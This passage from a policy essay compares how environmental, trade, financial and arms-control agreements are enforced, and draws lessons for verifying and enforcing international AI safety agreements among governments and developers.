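How far these results apply to AI depends first on who suffers from a breach. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* points out that in disarmament a single violator can endanger everyone, which is why independent inspection is so important there.

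A secret training run that gave one country a military advantage would resemble a breach of a disarmament treaty. Its rivals would have strong reasons to look for such runs and respond, which they rarely have when a foreign government mistreats its own citizens. The poor record of human rights treaties therefore probably understates how much pressure an AI agreement could create. But the same advantage makes cheating more tempting, and a country cannot undo a rival's lead in AI as easily as it can match a tariff. So the success of trade treaties without formal penalties is only weak evidence that an AI treaty could work without them.

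Other AI promises are much closer to the promises in human rights treaties. If a government promised to protect its public from unsafe products, or not to use AI to monitor its critics, other governments would lose little if it broke that promise. Enforcement would be left mostly to courts, journalists and campaigners at home. They would probably be better at enforcing promises whose breach is easy to see, such as a duty to publish a safety report, than a limit on what a company does inside its own data centers. They could do little in China, where the courts are not independent of the country's leaders.

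Hoffman and colleagues found signs that treaties negotiated by fewer countries worked better, and Poirier mentions groups of fewer than about five. An AI agreement might benefit from this because few countries can build frontier models, but Poirier suggests that small groups may succeed because their members are already like-minded, and the United States and China are not. The review covered only treaties among more than two countries, so it offers no direct evidence about an agreement between those two alone or about promises made by companies.

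Anyone evaluating an AI agreement will face the problems that divided Simmons and von Stein. A company that signs a safety pledge may have started the promised tests a year earlier, so researchers who begin their comparison on the day of signature will miss the change or misread its cause. Fariss's problem may be even harder to avoid. An agreement that required companies to report accidents would probably increase the number of known accidents, even if it made AI safer. To separate changes in safety from changes in reporting, researchers would need a record of accidents from before the agreement, collected by the same rules.

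## What environmental agreements show

Case histories can show what happened after a single breach, which averages across many treaties hide. Three environmental agreements are useful to compare because they treat coercion differently. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on gases that damage the ozone layer, offers aid to members and limits trade with non-members. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had a formal penalty for countries that missed their emissions targets. The Paris Agreement of 2015 has no penalty.

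### How the Montreal Protocol works

The ozone layer shields life on Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, destroy ozone. The Montreal Protocol required industrialized countries to stop making and importing CFCs by 1996 and developing countries to do so by 2010, with small exceptions.

Under Article 7 of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, each government reports every year how much of each gas its country made, imported and exported. Article 10 created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrialized countries pay the extra costs that developing countries face in complying. If a refrigerator factory needs new equipment to use a different gas, for example, the fund can pay for the equipment but not for a bigger factory. When governments set up the fund in 1990, they budgeted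 $160 million for its first three years and agreed to raise this to $240 million if China and India joined the protocol.

Article 8 called for a procedure to deal with breaches. A country can report another country or itself, and the protocol's secretariat can start a case, though it was very reluctant to do so in the early years. A committee of ten countries examines the case and recommends to the full membership how to respond. A United Nations handbook lists three kinds of response: assistance, a caution, and the suspension of rights under the protocol, such as the right to trade in the gases or to receive money from the fund.

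Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol restricts trade with countries outside the protocol. Members may not buy CFCs from them, sell CFCs to them or import their products that contain CFCs. An outside country is exempt if it shows that it meets the protocol's requirements anyway. These limits are a borderline case of coercive enforcement, because a country that never joined has not broken a promise. But a member that leaves faces the same limits.

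### Russia's missed deadline

The first serious test came in 1995, when Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland, Russia and Ukraine jointly warned the other members that they might fail to meet their obligations. According to the UN Environment Programme's *Decision VII/18*, the committee treated this warning as a self-report. Russia was arguably already behind on reporting its data and paying into the Multilateral Fund. Its economy had collapsed, its factories could not afford to convert, and as an industrialized country it could not receive money from the fund.

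The members acted before the deadline passed. UNEP's *Decision VII/17* on Belarus and *Decision VII/19* on Ukraine found both countries compliant in 1995 but at risk of a breach in 1996.

The members both helped and pressured Russia. They recommended international aid but made payment depend on Russia making progress and reporting complete data. Over Russia's objections, they also allowed it to export the gases only to a few neighboring countries. Donors then paid to convert factories that used CFCs and to close the plants that made them. Russia stopped production at the end of 2000, about five years late.

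Most of this case fits the managerial school's account. Russia lacked money, admitted its problem and complied once others helped to pay. But the donors could have withheld the money, and Russia had few other sources, so the case can't show whether unconditional aid would have worked as well. It also doesn't show how a government that wanted to cheat would behave. A state that hid a training run to gain a military lead would have no reason to report itself in exchange for aid.

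### How air measurements exposed a hidden breach

Scientists discovered the most serious later breach only because they were measuring the air. According to official figures, countries had made almost no CFC-11, a gas used mainly in insulating foam, since 2006. Old foam and refrigerators still leaked it, but the amount in the atmosphere should have kept falling.

*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell at a constant rate from 2002 to 2012 and then only about half as fast. The slowdown alone did not prove a breach, because changes in the upper atmosphere can also affect how quickly the gas disappears. But the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres also grew by 50%, which suggested new emissions in the north. At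 the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 levels began to rise and fall with those of other industrial pollutants, as would happen if the gases came from the same places.

The team estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, although atmospheric changes might account for up to half of that. The increase did not seem to come from old stocks, so someone was probably making the gas again.

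Rigby, Park and colleagues' *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019) looked for the source using stations closer to it, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Passing plumes of pollution caused short spikes of CFC-11 there, and the spikes grew after 2012. The team used weather models to trace the spikes to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions from the region were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. According to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*, this rise accounts for about 40% to 60% of the global increase. Stations in Europe, North America and Australia recorded no similar rise, but many parts of the world have no station nearby, so the source of the rest is uncertain.

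Investigators on the ground identified Chinese foam makers as the probable users of CFC-11. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* describes the campaign group's own 2018 inquiry, which found widespread illegal use of the chemical among these companies.

Emissions then fell quickly. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) puts eastern China's emissions at 5,000 tonnes in 2019, about 10,000 tonnes below the 2014–2017 average and no higher than before the breach. Other countries had not imposed sanctions, but the Chinese government had inspected foam makers and prosecuted offenders, so domestic coercion did play a part.

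Exposure may explain only part of the fall in emissions, because production may have started to drop before Montzka and colleagues published their findings in May 2018. Emissions of two related chemicals began to fall one to two years before those of CFC-11 itself, which suggests that production dropped during 2017 and 2018. The breach may also have left up to 112,000 extra tonnes of CFC-11 in foam and other products in eastern China by 2019, and this will leak out over many years.

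The protocol's own reporting system missed all of this. Governments reported almost no production while factories were making thousands of tonnes. The breach began around 2013, so it took about five years for anyone to publish evidence of it and six to identify the provinces responsible.

### Aid, trade limits or cheap substitutes

Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and CFC production has almost ended. Barrett, whose theory predicts that a broad, deep agreement needs payments or penalties, gives much of the credit to the treaty's limits on trade with non-members. A country that stayed out risked losing both suppliers and export markets. Members rarely had to carry out this threat, which may be because the threat itself persuaded countries to join.

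The timing suggests that aid did more than trade limits to persuade China and India, the two largest cases, to join the Montreal Protocol. The trade limits were in the 1987 text, but both countries stayed out until the other countries agreed in 1990 to create the fund. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both had large home markets and could make their own CFCs, so they had less to fear from trade limits than a small country that exported refrigerators. The limits may have mattered more for such exporters. Most developing countries faced the limits and the offer of aid at the same time, so it's hard to measure their separate effects.

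Neither might have been enough if CFCs had been hard to replace. A few chemical companies made most of them and could profit from selling substitutes. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol's original cuts would cost the United States $21 billion. It also estimated that the cuts would bring the country about $1.4 trillion in benefits even if no other country acted, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, so on those figures the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma.

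Compliance can fail when substitutes are less attractive, as it did in China. Some foam makers there went back to CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Multilateral Fund had already paid for China's foam industry to convert, so lack of capacity does not explain the relapse. The aid made it possible for companies to comply, but they still needed a reason to continue.

### Why Kyoto's penalty did not hold Canada

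Fossil fuels had no such cheap substitutes in 1997, when governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol. Industrialized countries accepted binding targets to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels over 2008–2012. Developing countries had no targets, and the United States never ratified the agreement.

The Kyoto Protocol's compliance committee had one branch that gave advice and an enforcement branch that could impose consequences. A country that missed its target would have to make up the difference in the next period, plus 30%. If it emitted 100 million tonnes too much, for example, its next allowance would shrink by 130 million tonnes. It would also have to submit a plan for returning to compliance and would lose the right to sell emission allowances to other countries.

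This penalty's main weakness was that it depended on the next period's targets, which countries had yet to negotiate. A country that expected a deduction could demand an easier target or refuse to accept any target. It could also leave the protocol with a year's notice.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below the 1990 level, but by 2009 they were about 17% above it. In December 2011 the government announced that it would withdraw, and the environment minister, Peter Kent, said that staying in would mean spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars on other countries' allowances. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the first commitment period ended, so the protocol's enforcement branch never ruled on whether Canada had met its target. Japan, Russia and New Zealand remained members but refused targets for the second period.

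The enforcement branch did better when compliance was easy. In 2008 it suspended Greece from emissions trading because of problems with its emissions data. Greece fixed its data system, and the branch lifted the suspension within the year.

Every country that still had a target at the end of the Kyoto Protocol's first period met it, some by buying allowances. But the former communist countries met theirs largely because their industries collapsed after 1990. In *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2012), Aichele and Felbermayr estimated that a target reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7%. They found no reduction in emissions from what its people consumed, because the country imported more carbon-intensive goods. In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies* (2017), Almer and Winkler compared major emitters that had targets with weighted combinations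 of countries that didn't, and found very little evidence that Kyoto reduced emissions.

A country that finds its target expensive can comply, accept the penalty or leave the agreement, and it will tend to choose the least burdensome option. Once the penalty is worse than leaving, making it harsher only gives the country more reason to leave. A country could leave the Kyoto Protocol with almost no consequences, whereas one that left the Montreal Protocol would face trade limits.

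### Pledges and reports under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement avoids this problem by requiring less of its members. Each country writes its own climate pledge, known as a nationally determined contribution, and must submit a new one every five years. It must also report on its progress every two years. But countries have no legal duty to achieve their targets, and the agreement describes its compliance committee as "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

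Technical experts review each progress report, and other countries can then question the reporting government in public. UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026), prepared by the presidency of the November 2026 COP31 climate conference in Turkey, gives the latest totals, as of mid-November. Countries had submitted 167 new pledges and 140 first progress reports, experts had completed 112 reviews, and 80 countries had taken part in the public questioning. The second progress reports are due on 31 December 2026.

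The Center for Global Sustainability's *The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced Transparency Framework* calls this a solid start. But governments and campaigners paid far less attention to the public stage than the system's designers had expected, which is a problem if criticism is meant to pressure governments. Some outsiders do use the reports. Elliott (2026), in *G20 Countries Have Submitted Climate Progress Reports for the First Time*, describes an analysis of whether the G20, a group of major economies, is keeping its 2030 pledges, and calls what the reports reveal "sobering".

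The Paris Agreement's compliance committee mostly pursues missing documents. Most countries missed the February 2025 deadline for new pledges, and many were late with their first progress reports. According to the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee*, the committee opened 208 cases, then sent letters and reminders, and offered consultations. By October 2025, 65 countries had submitted new pledges, and another 75 submitted theirs before the committee's next meeting. In July 2026, 45 countries still had no new pledge, according to Changemakr Asia's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026). Twelve of them had ignored repeated questions from the committee, so it invited them to its next meeting. C2ES, an American climate policy group, counted about 59 open cases in August.

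The letters may have helped, but many countries would probably have submitted their pledges late in any case, especially with a climate conference in November 2025. Submitting a document is also much easier than cutting emissions.

The pledges fall far short of the agreement's goals of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. The table compares two UN assessments, the first from Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026) and the second from Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints the UN Environment Programme's summary.

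| Assessment | Cut by 2035 if countries keep their pledges | Cut needed for 2°C | Cut needed for 1.5°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN climate secretariat, relative to 2019 | 6%, or 9% with conditional targets | 37% | 60% |
| UN Environment Programme, relative to 2025 | 11–15% | 24% | 45%, after a temporary overshoot |

Weak compliance explains little of this gap. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, and 2.6°C if every government met its targets for 2030 and 2035. Perfect enforcement of those targets would prevent only about 0.1°C of warming. The larger problem is that the targets are too weak, and penalties for missing them could make this worse, since countries that set their own targets could choose easier ones. Including long-term targets lowers the projection to 2.1°C, but many of those are due long after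 today's leaders will have left office.

Supporters of the agreement make a more favorable comparison. Stiell (2026), who runs the UN climate secretariat, says in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* that the world would be heading for well over 4°C without UN climate cooperation, compared with about 2.6°C if countries keep their current pledges. The COP31 draft attributes the higher figure only to "some projections" from before the agreement. Solar and wind power have also grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. The Paris Agreement may have encouraged some of that growth, but it probably isn't responsible for the whole difference in projected warming.

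The agreement also failed to keep the United States, which left for the second time on 27 January 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) adds that it is due to leave the underlying UN climate convention in 2027. Its departure is one reason the UN's estimate of the emissions cut by 2035 fell from 10% to 6% in a year. Volcovici's *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (2026) reports that visiting Democrats promised the country would return "with humility". It might return after a change of government, but other countries would then have to consider how long its next promise would last.

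### Which agreement AI resembles

| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of compliance | Low once substitutes were available | High for some countries, almost nothing for others | Each country chooses its own target |
| Ease of detection | Reports missed the CFC-11 breach, but air measurements revealed it after about five years | Fairly easy from national emissions data | Easy for missing documents, harder for progress toward varied targets |
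| Capacity | The fund pays developing countries' extra costs | Only industrialized countries had targets | Varies widely; many countries struggle to prepare reports |
| Penalty for breach | Possible suspension of rights | A larger cut in the next period | None |
| Cost of leaving | Limits on trade in the gases | Almost none | No formal cost |
| Result | CFC production almost ended | Canada left, and the effect on emissions was small or uncertain | Most countries submit pledges, but the pledges are too weak |

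Most current promises about AI safety resemble the Paris Agreement, because companies and governments largely choose their own commitments, report on themselves and face no penalty. A binding limit on frontier training would be more like the Kyoto Protocol, because compliance could be expensive and a party could avoid the penalty by leaving.

AI shares some useful features with the Montreal case. A few companies do most of the development, they can afford to comply, and they depend on specialized chips that members of an agreement could refuse to sell to outsiders. But foam makers could switch to another gas and keep selling foam, whereas a developer that gives up a more capable model may have nothing comparable to sell. A safety method that cost little and did not slow development would be the closest equivalent to a cheap substitute.

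Violations of an AI agreement would also be harder to detect. Scientists in other countries can sample the air for CFC-11, but a training run releases nothing comparable. A five-year detection lag was tolerable for CFC-11 because damage to the ozone layer builds up slowly, but an AI developer could train several generations of models in that time.

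## What trade and financial agreements show

Trade and finance were the only policy area in which Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties worked on average, and more than half of those treaties had no enforcement mechanism. Comparing three institutions that rely on coercion to different degrees helps show how much of this success depends on it. The World Trade Organization (WTO) lets its members punish one another. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, publishes lists of countries that fall short. The Basel Committee, which writes standards for bank regulation, only grades its members.

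### How a trade ruling leads to a penalty

WTO members promise to limit tariffs, subsidies and other barriers to trade. If one member thinks another has broken a promise and talks fail, it can take the case to a panel of experts. A member that loses and does not change its policy faces these steps:

1. It gets a "reasonable period of time" to comply, which the economist Anderson puts at three to 15 months in practice.
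2. If the two sides disagree about whether it has complied, the original panel decides.
3. If it has not, they negotiate compensation, usually in the form of better access to its market.
4. If they reach no deal within 20 days of the deadline, the winner can ask to retaliate. The members grant this unless all of them, including the winner, agree to refuse.
5. The loser can dispute the amount. Arbitrators then set a limit that matches the trade the winner is losing.
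6. The winner raises tariffs, preferably in the same sector. If that would not work, it can suspend other obligations, such as protecting the loser's copyrights.

The penalty covers only future losses. Vidigal (2025) explains in *Not So Member-Driven After All* that the system aims to change conduct and offers no reparation for past injury. A government can therefore break a rule for years and face no penalty if it stops before retaliation begins. The Bush administration kept its steel tariffs for about 20 months and dropped them in December 2003, just before the European Union (EU) was due to retaliate.

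WTO members rarely retaliate. Vidigal (2017) counted 64 original rulings that members adopted between 2007 and 2016 and only five authorizations to retaliate. Froese's *Negative Reciprocity* (2024) found 26 cases of authorized retaliation in the WTO's history, 18 of them against the United States. Members that won disputes did not always use their authorization, and the results varied.

| Dispute | Authorized retaliation per year | Outcome |
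|---|---|---|
| EU rules on banana imports | $191.4 million | The United States targeted well-known European products, and the EU agreed to new rules in 2001 |
| US tax breaks for exporters | Up to $4.04 billion | EU tariffs rose from 5% to 14%, and Congress repealed the tax breaks |
| US cotton subsidies | $147.4 million | The United States agreed to pay Brazil and modify its programs |
| EU ban on hormone-treated beef | $116.8 million for the United States | The EU largely kept its ban but gave American producers limited market access |
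| US limits on online gambling | $21 million | Antigua did not retaliate, and the United States offered about $2 million |

Froese argues that retaliation works mainly by giving the winner of a dispute something to bargain with. Antigua had little leverage because it depends on American imports, so retaliating would have hurt it more than the United States. Some of the successes, including the cotton case, ended in settlements rather than full compliance.

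These are also the hardest disputes, because most losers comply earlier. *WTO Retaliation* (2025) reports that members comply with the "vast majority" of rulings, although Taylor, a law professor, finds that some losing members have used gaps in the rules to delay compliance for long periods or permanently. Compliance may be high because the threat of retaliation works so well that winners seldom need to carry it out. But members may also comply because they expect to bring their own cases and want others to respect the rulings. Since a ruling normally came with the possibility of retaliation, the compliance rate alone cannot separate these explanations.

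### Missing reports and blocked rulings

WTO members also have to report their subsidies every two years, and nobody can retaliate against a member merely for failing to report. At the end of April 2026, 100 of the roughly 166 members (about 60%) had not submitted their 2025 reports, according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Flags Poor Subsidy Reporting Compliance, Urges Transparency* (2026). Some of these reports will arrive late, but 80 members (48%) had still not submitted their 2021 reports.

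The share of WTO members that failed to report rose from 25% in 1995 to 48% in 2017, according to secretariat figures that Atieno reported for ScienceAfrica. The committee in charge has tried both publicity and capacity building, repeatedly expressing concern and encouraging members to ask for technical help.

Rulings and reporting duties differ in more than their penalties, so the contrast between them supports the enforcement school less than it seems to. A country that wins a ruling is losing money and will keep complaining. A missing report harms everyone only slightly, and many of the missing reports may come from small countries whose subsidies matter little to others. A government that subsidizes heavily also has a reason not to report, because its report could help a competitor prepare a case. An AI agreement that relied on self-reporting would face the same problem, since the developers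 with the most to hide would have the least reason to report.

The WTO's enforcement system broke down in December 2019. The United States had blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, until it had too few judges to hear cases. The trade lawyer Nicolas Lamp explains in BRINK's *What Just Happened at the WTO?* that a panel ruling becomes binding automatically unless someone appeals. A losing member can now block a ruling by appealing it, because the Appellate Body cannot hear the appeal. Lawyers call this an appeal "into the void". Members had done this with 32 rulings by April 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *Appellate Body*.

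But not every losing member has appealed into the void. Pahis (2024), in *Appeals after the Appellate Body*, catalogs the cases from 2020 to 2022 and finds that some members did, some used arbitration instead and others did not appeal. Some members, including the EU and China, have agreed to arbitrate appeals among themselves. Members can also still settle after a ruling is blocked. In 2023, India and the United States ended six disputes by agreement, including some that were stuck on appeal.

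These studies track what happened to rulings and do not measure whether members now break trade rules more often. The breakdown removed the legal route to retaliation, but governments could still retaliate on their own. The EU changed its law in 2021 so that it could do this when an opponent blocks a ruling by appealing to the defunct appeals court. Several countries had already retaliated against the American tariffs of 2018 without waiting for a ruling. Canada, Mexico, the EU and Britain eventually obtained partial relief, but Froese finds that retaliation by China, Turkey and Russia produced no deal. The trading system therefore still involves coercion without the appeals court. Large economies can still retaliate, while small ones have lost much of what a ruling gave them.

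### How a public list becomes a cost

FATF has about 40 members and no power to fine or sanction anyone. It has written 40 recommendations, such as making terrorist financing a crime and requiring banks to check their customers' identities. *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) describes how FATF checks whether countries follow them. About once a decade, experts from other countries visit, interview officials and banks, and publish a report known as a mutual evaluation. They grade the country's laws on a four-step scale from "compliant" to "not compliant" and separately grade how well its system works in practice. A follow-up report comes three years later. FATF and its regional partners evaluated 194 jurisdictions in the last full round.

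A country with too many failing grades gets time to improve. If it does not do enough, FATF may put it on one of two lists:

- **The grey list** names countries that have promised to fix their problems within an agreed time. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) describes them as "actively working" with the organization, and they face extra monitoring but no formal penalty.
- **The black list** names the countries that FATF considers most dangerous. It asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, which can include restricting transactions. For Myanmar it asks only for closer checks.

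In October 2026 FATF removed Bulgaria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from its grey list. It kept Vietnam on the list and warned it about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*). A US Treasury agency then told American banks to consider FATF's position when reviewing their procedures, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

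In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, the political scientist Julia Morse described how banks put pressure on countries listed by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which she calls "unofficial market enforcement". Regulators fine banks that fail to screen risky customers. Standard Chartered, for example, paid $1.1 billion over money laundering and sanctions breaches. Banks therefore need a simple way to judge which countries are risky, and they use the FATF list. They delay payments to and from listed countries, charge more or close accounts. Local banks then lose business and press their own government to pass the laws that FATF wants.

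*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) tested whether being listed by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) led countries to change their laws. In 2009 about 20 countries had strong laws against financing terrorism, and about six years later more than 100 did. None of the countries that FATF later listed had a strong law in 2009, compared with about 20% of the others. Yet almost all listed countries had adopted one within five years of listing, while an unlisted country had about a 25% chance of doing so over the same time.

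Morse also estimates that listed countries are eight times as likely to adopt these laws. That probably refers to the rate of adoption at any given moment. If 25% of unlisted countries adopt a law over 60 months at a steady rate, then at eight times that rate, 90% of listed countries would adopt it in the same period, which roughly matches the other figures.

The usual selection effect does not easily explain this result, because the countries with the weakest laws changed fastest. But grey-listed countries have also promised FATF that they will reform, which some may have planned to do anyway, and FATF tells them exactly what to fix. Some of the effect could come from commitment and guidance rather than lost business.

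### Do banks really react?

Morse found that listing was associated with a drop of about 14% in what listed countries owed to foreign banks. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) questioned this account in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*. The original analysis included only ten of the 47 listed countries because figures were missing for the rest. With all 47 included, the estimated drop shrank to about 2%, too small to distinguish from zero. Case-Ruchala and Nance also found no clear harm to foreign investment or development aid. Banks can consult many competing lists and buy detailed information about individual customers, so they may learn little from a country's place on one list.

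Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, used more frequent data and looked for sudden changes when FATF published its decisions. They estimate that grey-listing reduces money flowing into a country by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. Countries recover only 40% to 70% of the loss after delisting, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have cut. The losses fall mainly on emerging and developing economies and on countries that are more open to trade and foreign capital.

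The new estimates make it more likely that the cost is real, though its size remains uncertain. Governments may also have changed their laws because they feared a larger cost than they would have suffered. That fear would still have influenced them, but its influence could fade if they learned that the cost was small.

Public lists that move markets fall between reputation and coercion. Banks care about the grey list largely because governments fine them for dealing with the wrong customers. Governments also write lists into law. The European Commission, for instance, has a legal mandate to identify high-risk countries outside the EU. The grey list therefore seems closer to coercion than an ordinary bad reputation is, and it is weak evidence that publicity would work without a regulator's backing.

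### Better laws, but not clearly less crime

Passing laws is the easiest part of what FATF asks countries to do. Morse said in the UCLA Burkle Center talk that nearly every country now has robust laws on money laundering and terrorist financing, but banks do not always follow them. In earlier field experiments, researchers posed as suspicious customers and found that many banks would serve them, including banks in the rich countries that lead FATF.

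Fracassi and colleagues compared countries under evaluation with countries waiting their turn. Since FATF sets the order years ahead, a country's turn should have little to do with its current crime rate. Evaluations increased the detection of money laundering by 31%, but had no measurable effect on drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption or fraud over the next four years. Nearly universal compliance on paper has therefore not yet produced clear evidence of less crime. This does not prove that the rules fail, because crime data are poor, four years may be too short, and better policing can raise recorded crime while reducing actual crime.

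A more encouraging result from the same study is that countries respond to peer review, at least in what the assessors grade. More than 85% of countries' improvement came in the three years between an evaluation and its follow-up report, and less than 15% came in the seven or so years when nobody was checking.

The pressure can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Some banks avoid whole countries, which makes it harder for poor people there to receive money from relatives abroad. According to Just Security, the Civic Advisory Hub, an African advocacy group, argues that listing leads to overreaction more often than real reform. An AI safety list could similarly lead suppliers to abandon small developers or poor countries instead of checking what they do.

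### Bank rules without legal force

The Basel Committee brings together central banks and bank regulators from 28 jurisdictions. Its best-known standards set how much capital a bank must have to absorb losses. They have no legal force until each jurisdiction adopts them, and the committee cannot punish one that doesn't. Since 2012, teams from other members have compared each member's rules with the standards, graded those rules on a four-point scale and published the result. Members have often corrected their rules during the review.

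Members of the Basel Committee have a good record of adopting its main banking rules and a weaker one on rules that banks oppose. After the 2008 financial crisis, every member adopted the new capital requirements, although the EU and the United States started a year late. In 2014 reviewers gave the EU the second-lowest grade, "materially non-compliant", partly because it exempted some derivatives from a capital charge. The EU kept that exemption when it rewrote its rules ten years later.

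Members agreed on a final set of reforms in 2017, to start in 2022, then postponed them for a year because of the pandemic. The EU began applying most of them in 2025, and Britain delayed its version until 2027. American regulators proposed their version in 2023 but promised to soften it after banks campaigned against it. Once the memory of the crisis faded, objections from a powerful industry influenced regulators more than a poor grade or a missed deadline did.

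Peer review accounts for only part of Basel's successes. Banks with too little capital may have to pay more to borrow, and foreign regulators can refuse to admit banks from poorly supervised countries. The Basel record therefore shows that states can adopt costly rules without formal penalties between them, but these states were operating in a market that already gave them reasons to do so.

### Who could play the role of the banks in AI?

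Publicity became damaging in finance because markets reacted to it, countries needed foreign banks every day, and fairly few large banks controlled access to the system. Some researchers have proposed copying the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) for AI, and several kinds of company could in principle play the banks' role.

Chip supply is even more concentrated than banking. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines used to produce them. But a supplier cannot stop a chip it has already sold from working, so a threat to cut off supply applies mainly to the next generation of hardware.

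Cloud firms rent out computing power and can cut off a customer at once, much as a bank can block a payment, but their incentives are worse. A global bank loses little profit by leaving a small, risky country, while a leading AI developer may be one of a cloud firm's largest customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also build their own models and have invested in other developers, so they would be judging their partners and competitors.

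Insurers could charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. But they have little data for pricing rare disasters, and some have tried to exclude AI risks altogether. Developers can also go without insurance unless a law or a customer requires it.

Investors may punish a company for breaking a safety promise if they expect lawsuits or lost customers. But they may reward the company if the breach lets it release a better model sooner.

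These companies lack the banks' reason to react, because regulators do not generally fine a supplier for serving a developer that broke a safety promise. Export controls come closest, but they mostly restrict sales by destination and military use, not by a developer's safety record. Governments could impose a duty on suppliers like the one banks have, but the system would then rely on domestic coercion, as banking does. It would also need grades that suppliers trusted and more frequent reviews than FATF's, since a developer can replace its best model several times in a year.

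The hardest problem is that such pressure works best on countries that need the gatekeepers more than the gatekeepers need them. It could discourage smaller states from hosting developers who want to escape the rules. But a list would put much less pressure on the two leading AI powers, because the United States is home to most of the gatekeepers and China is trying to replace them with its own.

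## What arms control shows

Blacklists and supply cut-offs put little pressure on the most powerful states, yet these states have sometimes agreed to limit their weapons. Those agreements are the closest precedent for one between the leading AI powers, because in both cases each side fears what the other might gain. The stakes are higher than in trade, since a country could lose a war if a military rival breaks a promise, rather than just some exports.

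Arms control agreements are also rare, even though a limit that preserved the balance of power would save both sides money (Coe and Vaynman 2019, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*). The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. But a state could remove the other's fear by letting inspectors in, which leaves unexplained why states so often refuse.

### Why inspections can reveal too much

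Arms inspectors can see more than they came to check. A visit that confirms a base has no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base. An inspection system therefore has to make cheating too likely to be discovered to be worth trying, without teaching the inspecting side so much that attacking or racing ahead becomes its better option. Suppose a 60% chance of discovery would deter cheating. If inspections reveal too much only once that chance reaches 70%, any system between the two will work. If they already reveal too much at 50%, no system will work, even though both sides want a deal.

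How closely a state needs watching depends on how fast it could succeed in secret. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state keeps its promise not to arm if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret program succeeds in a given round, and τ is the chance that the other side detects one that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the deal can offer the state for complying, G is what the state gains by succeeding instead of getting caught, k is the cost of the program, and δ is the discount factor. With δ = 0.9, S = 10, G = 50 and k = 1, a 32% chance of detection in each round is enough to deter cheating if λ is 10%. If λ is 20%, the chance of detection has to be 86%. If λ is above about 22%, even certain detection is not enough, because the program too often succeeds before anyone can react.

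Coe and Vaynman exclude that last case by assuming that a cheater makes only modest progress between checks. Then, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. The other side would learn of a breach at once and could respond as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by trying one. The assumption suits shipyards and missile factories but may not suit AI, where a single training run could produce a large jump in capability.

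The two requirements conflict less when the weapon is large, slow to build and unlike anything civilian. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could see them under construction. Spies could not catch small excesses in tonnage, but the British Admiralty thought these hardly mattered. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, since a factory could switch quickly from civilian to military planes. Britain refused to admit inspectors because it feared they would discover how low its stocks of war material were, and that France would then stop relying on Britain's promise of protection.

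Mistaking resistance to inspection for evidence of a violation can have serious consequences. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. It had reason to fear that inspections would endanger Saddam Hussein, because the office that had hidden the weapons also guarded him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war. A government that keeps inspectors out of an AI data center might also be protecting something other than a banned training run.

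### Two attempts to ban the same missiles

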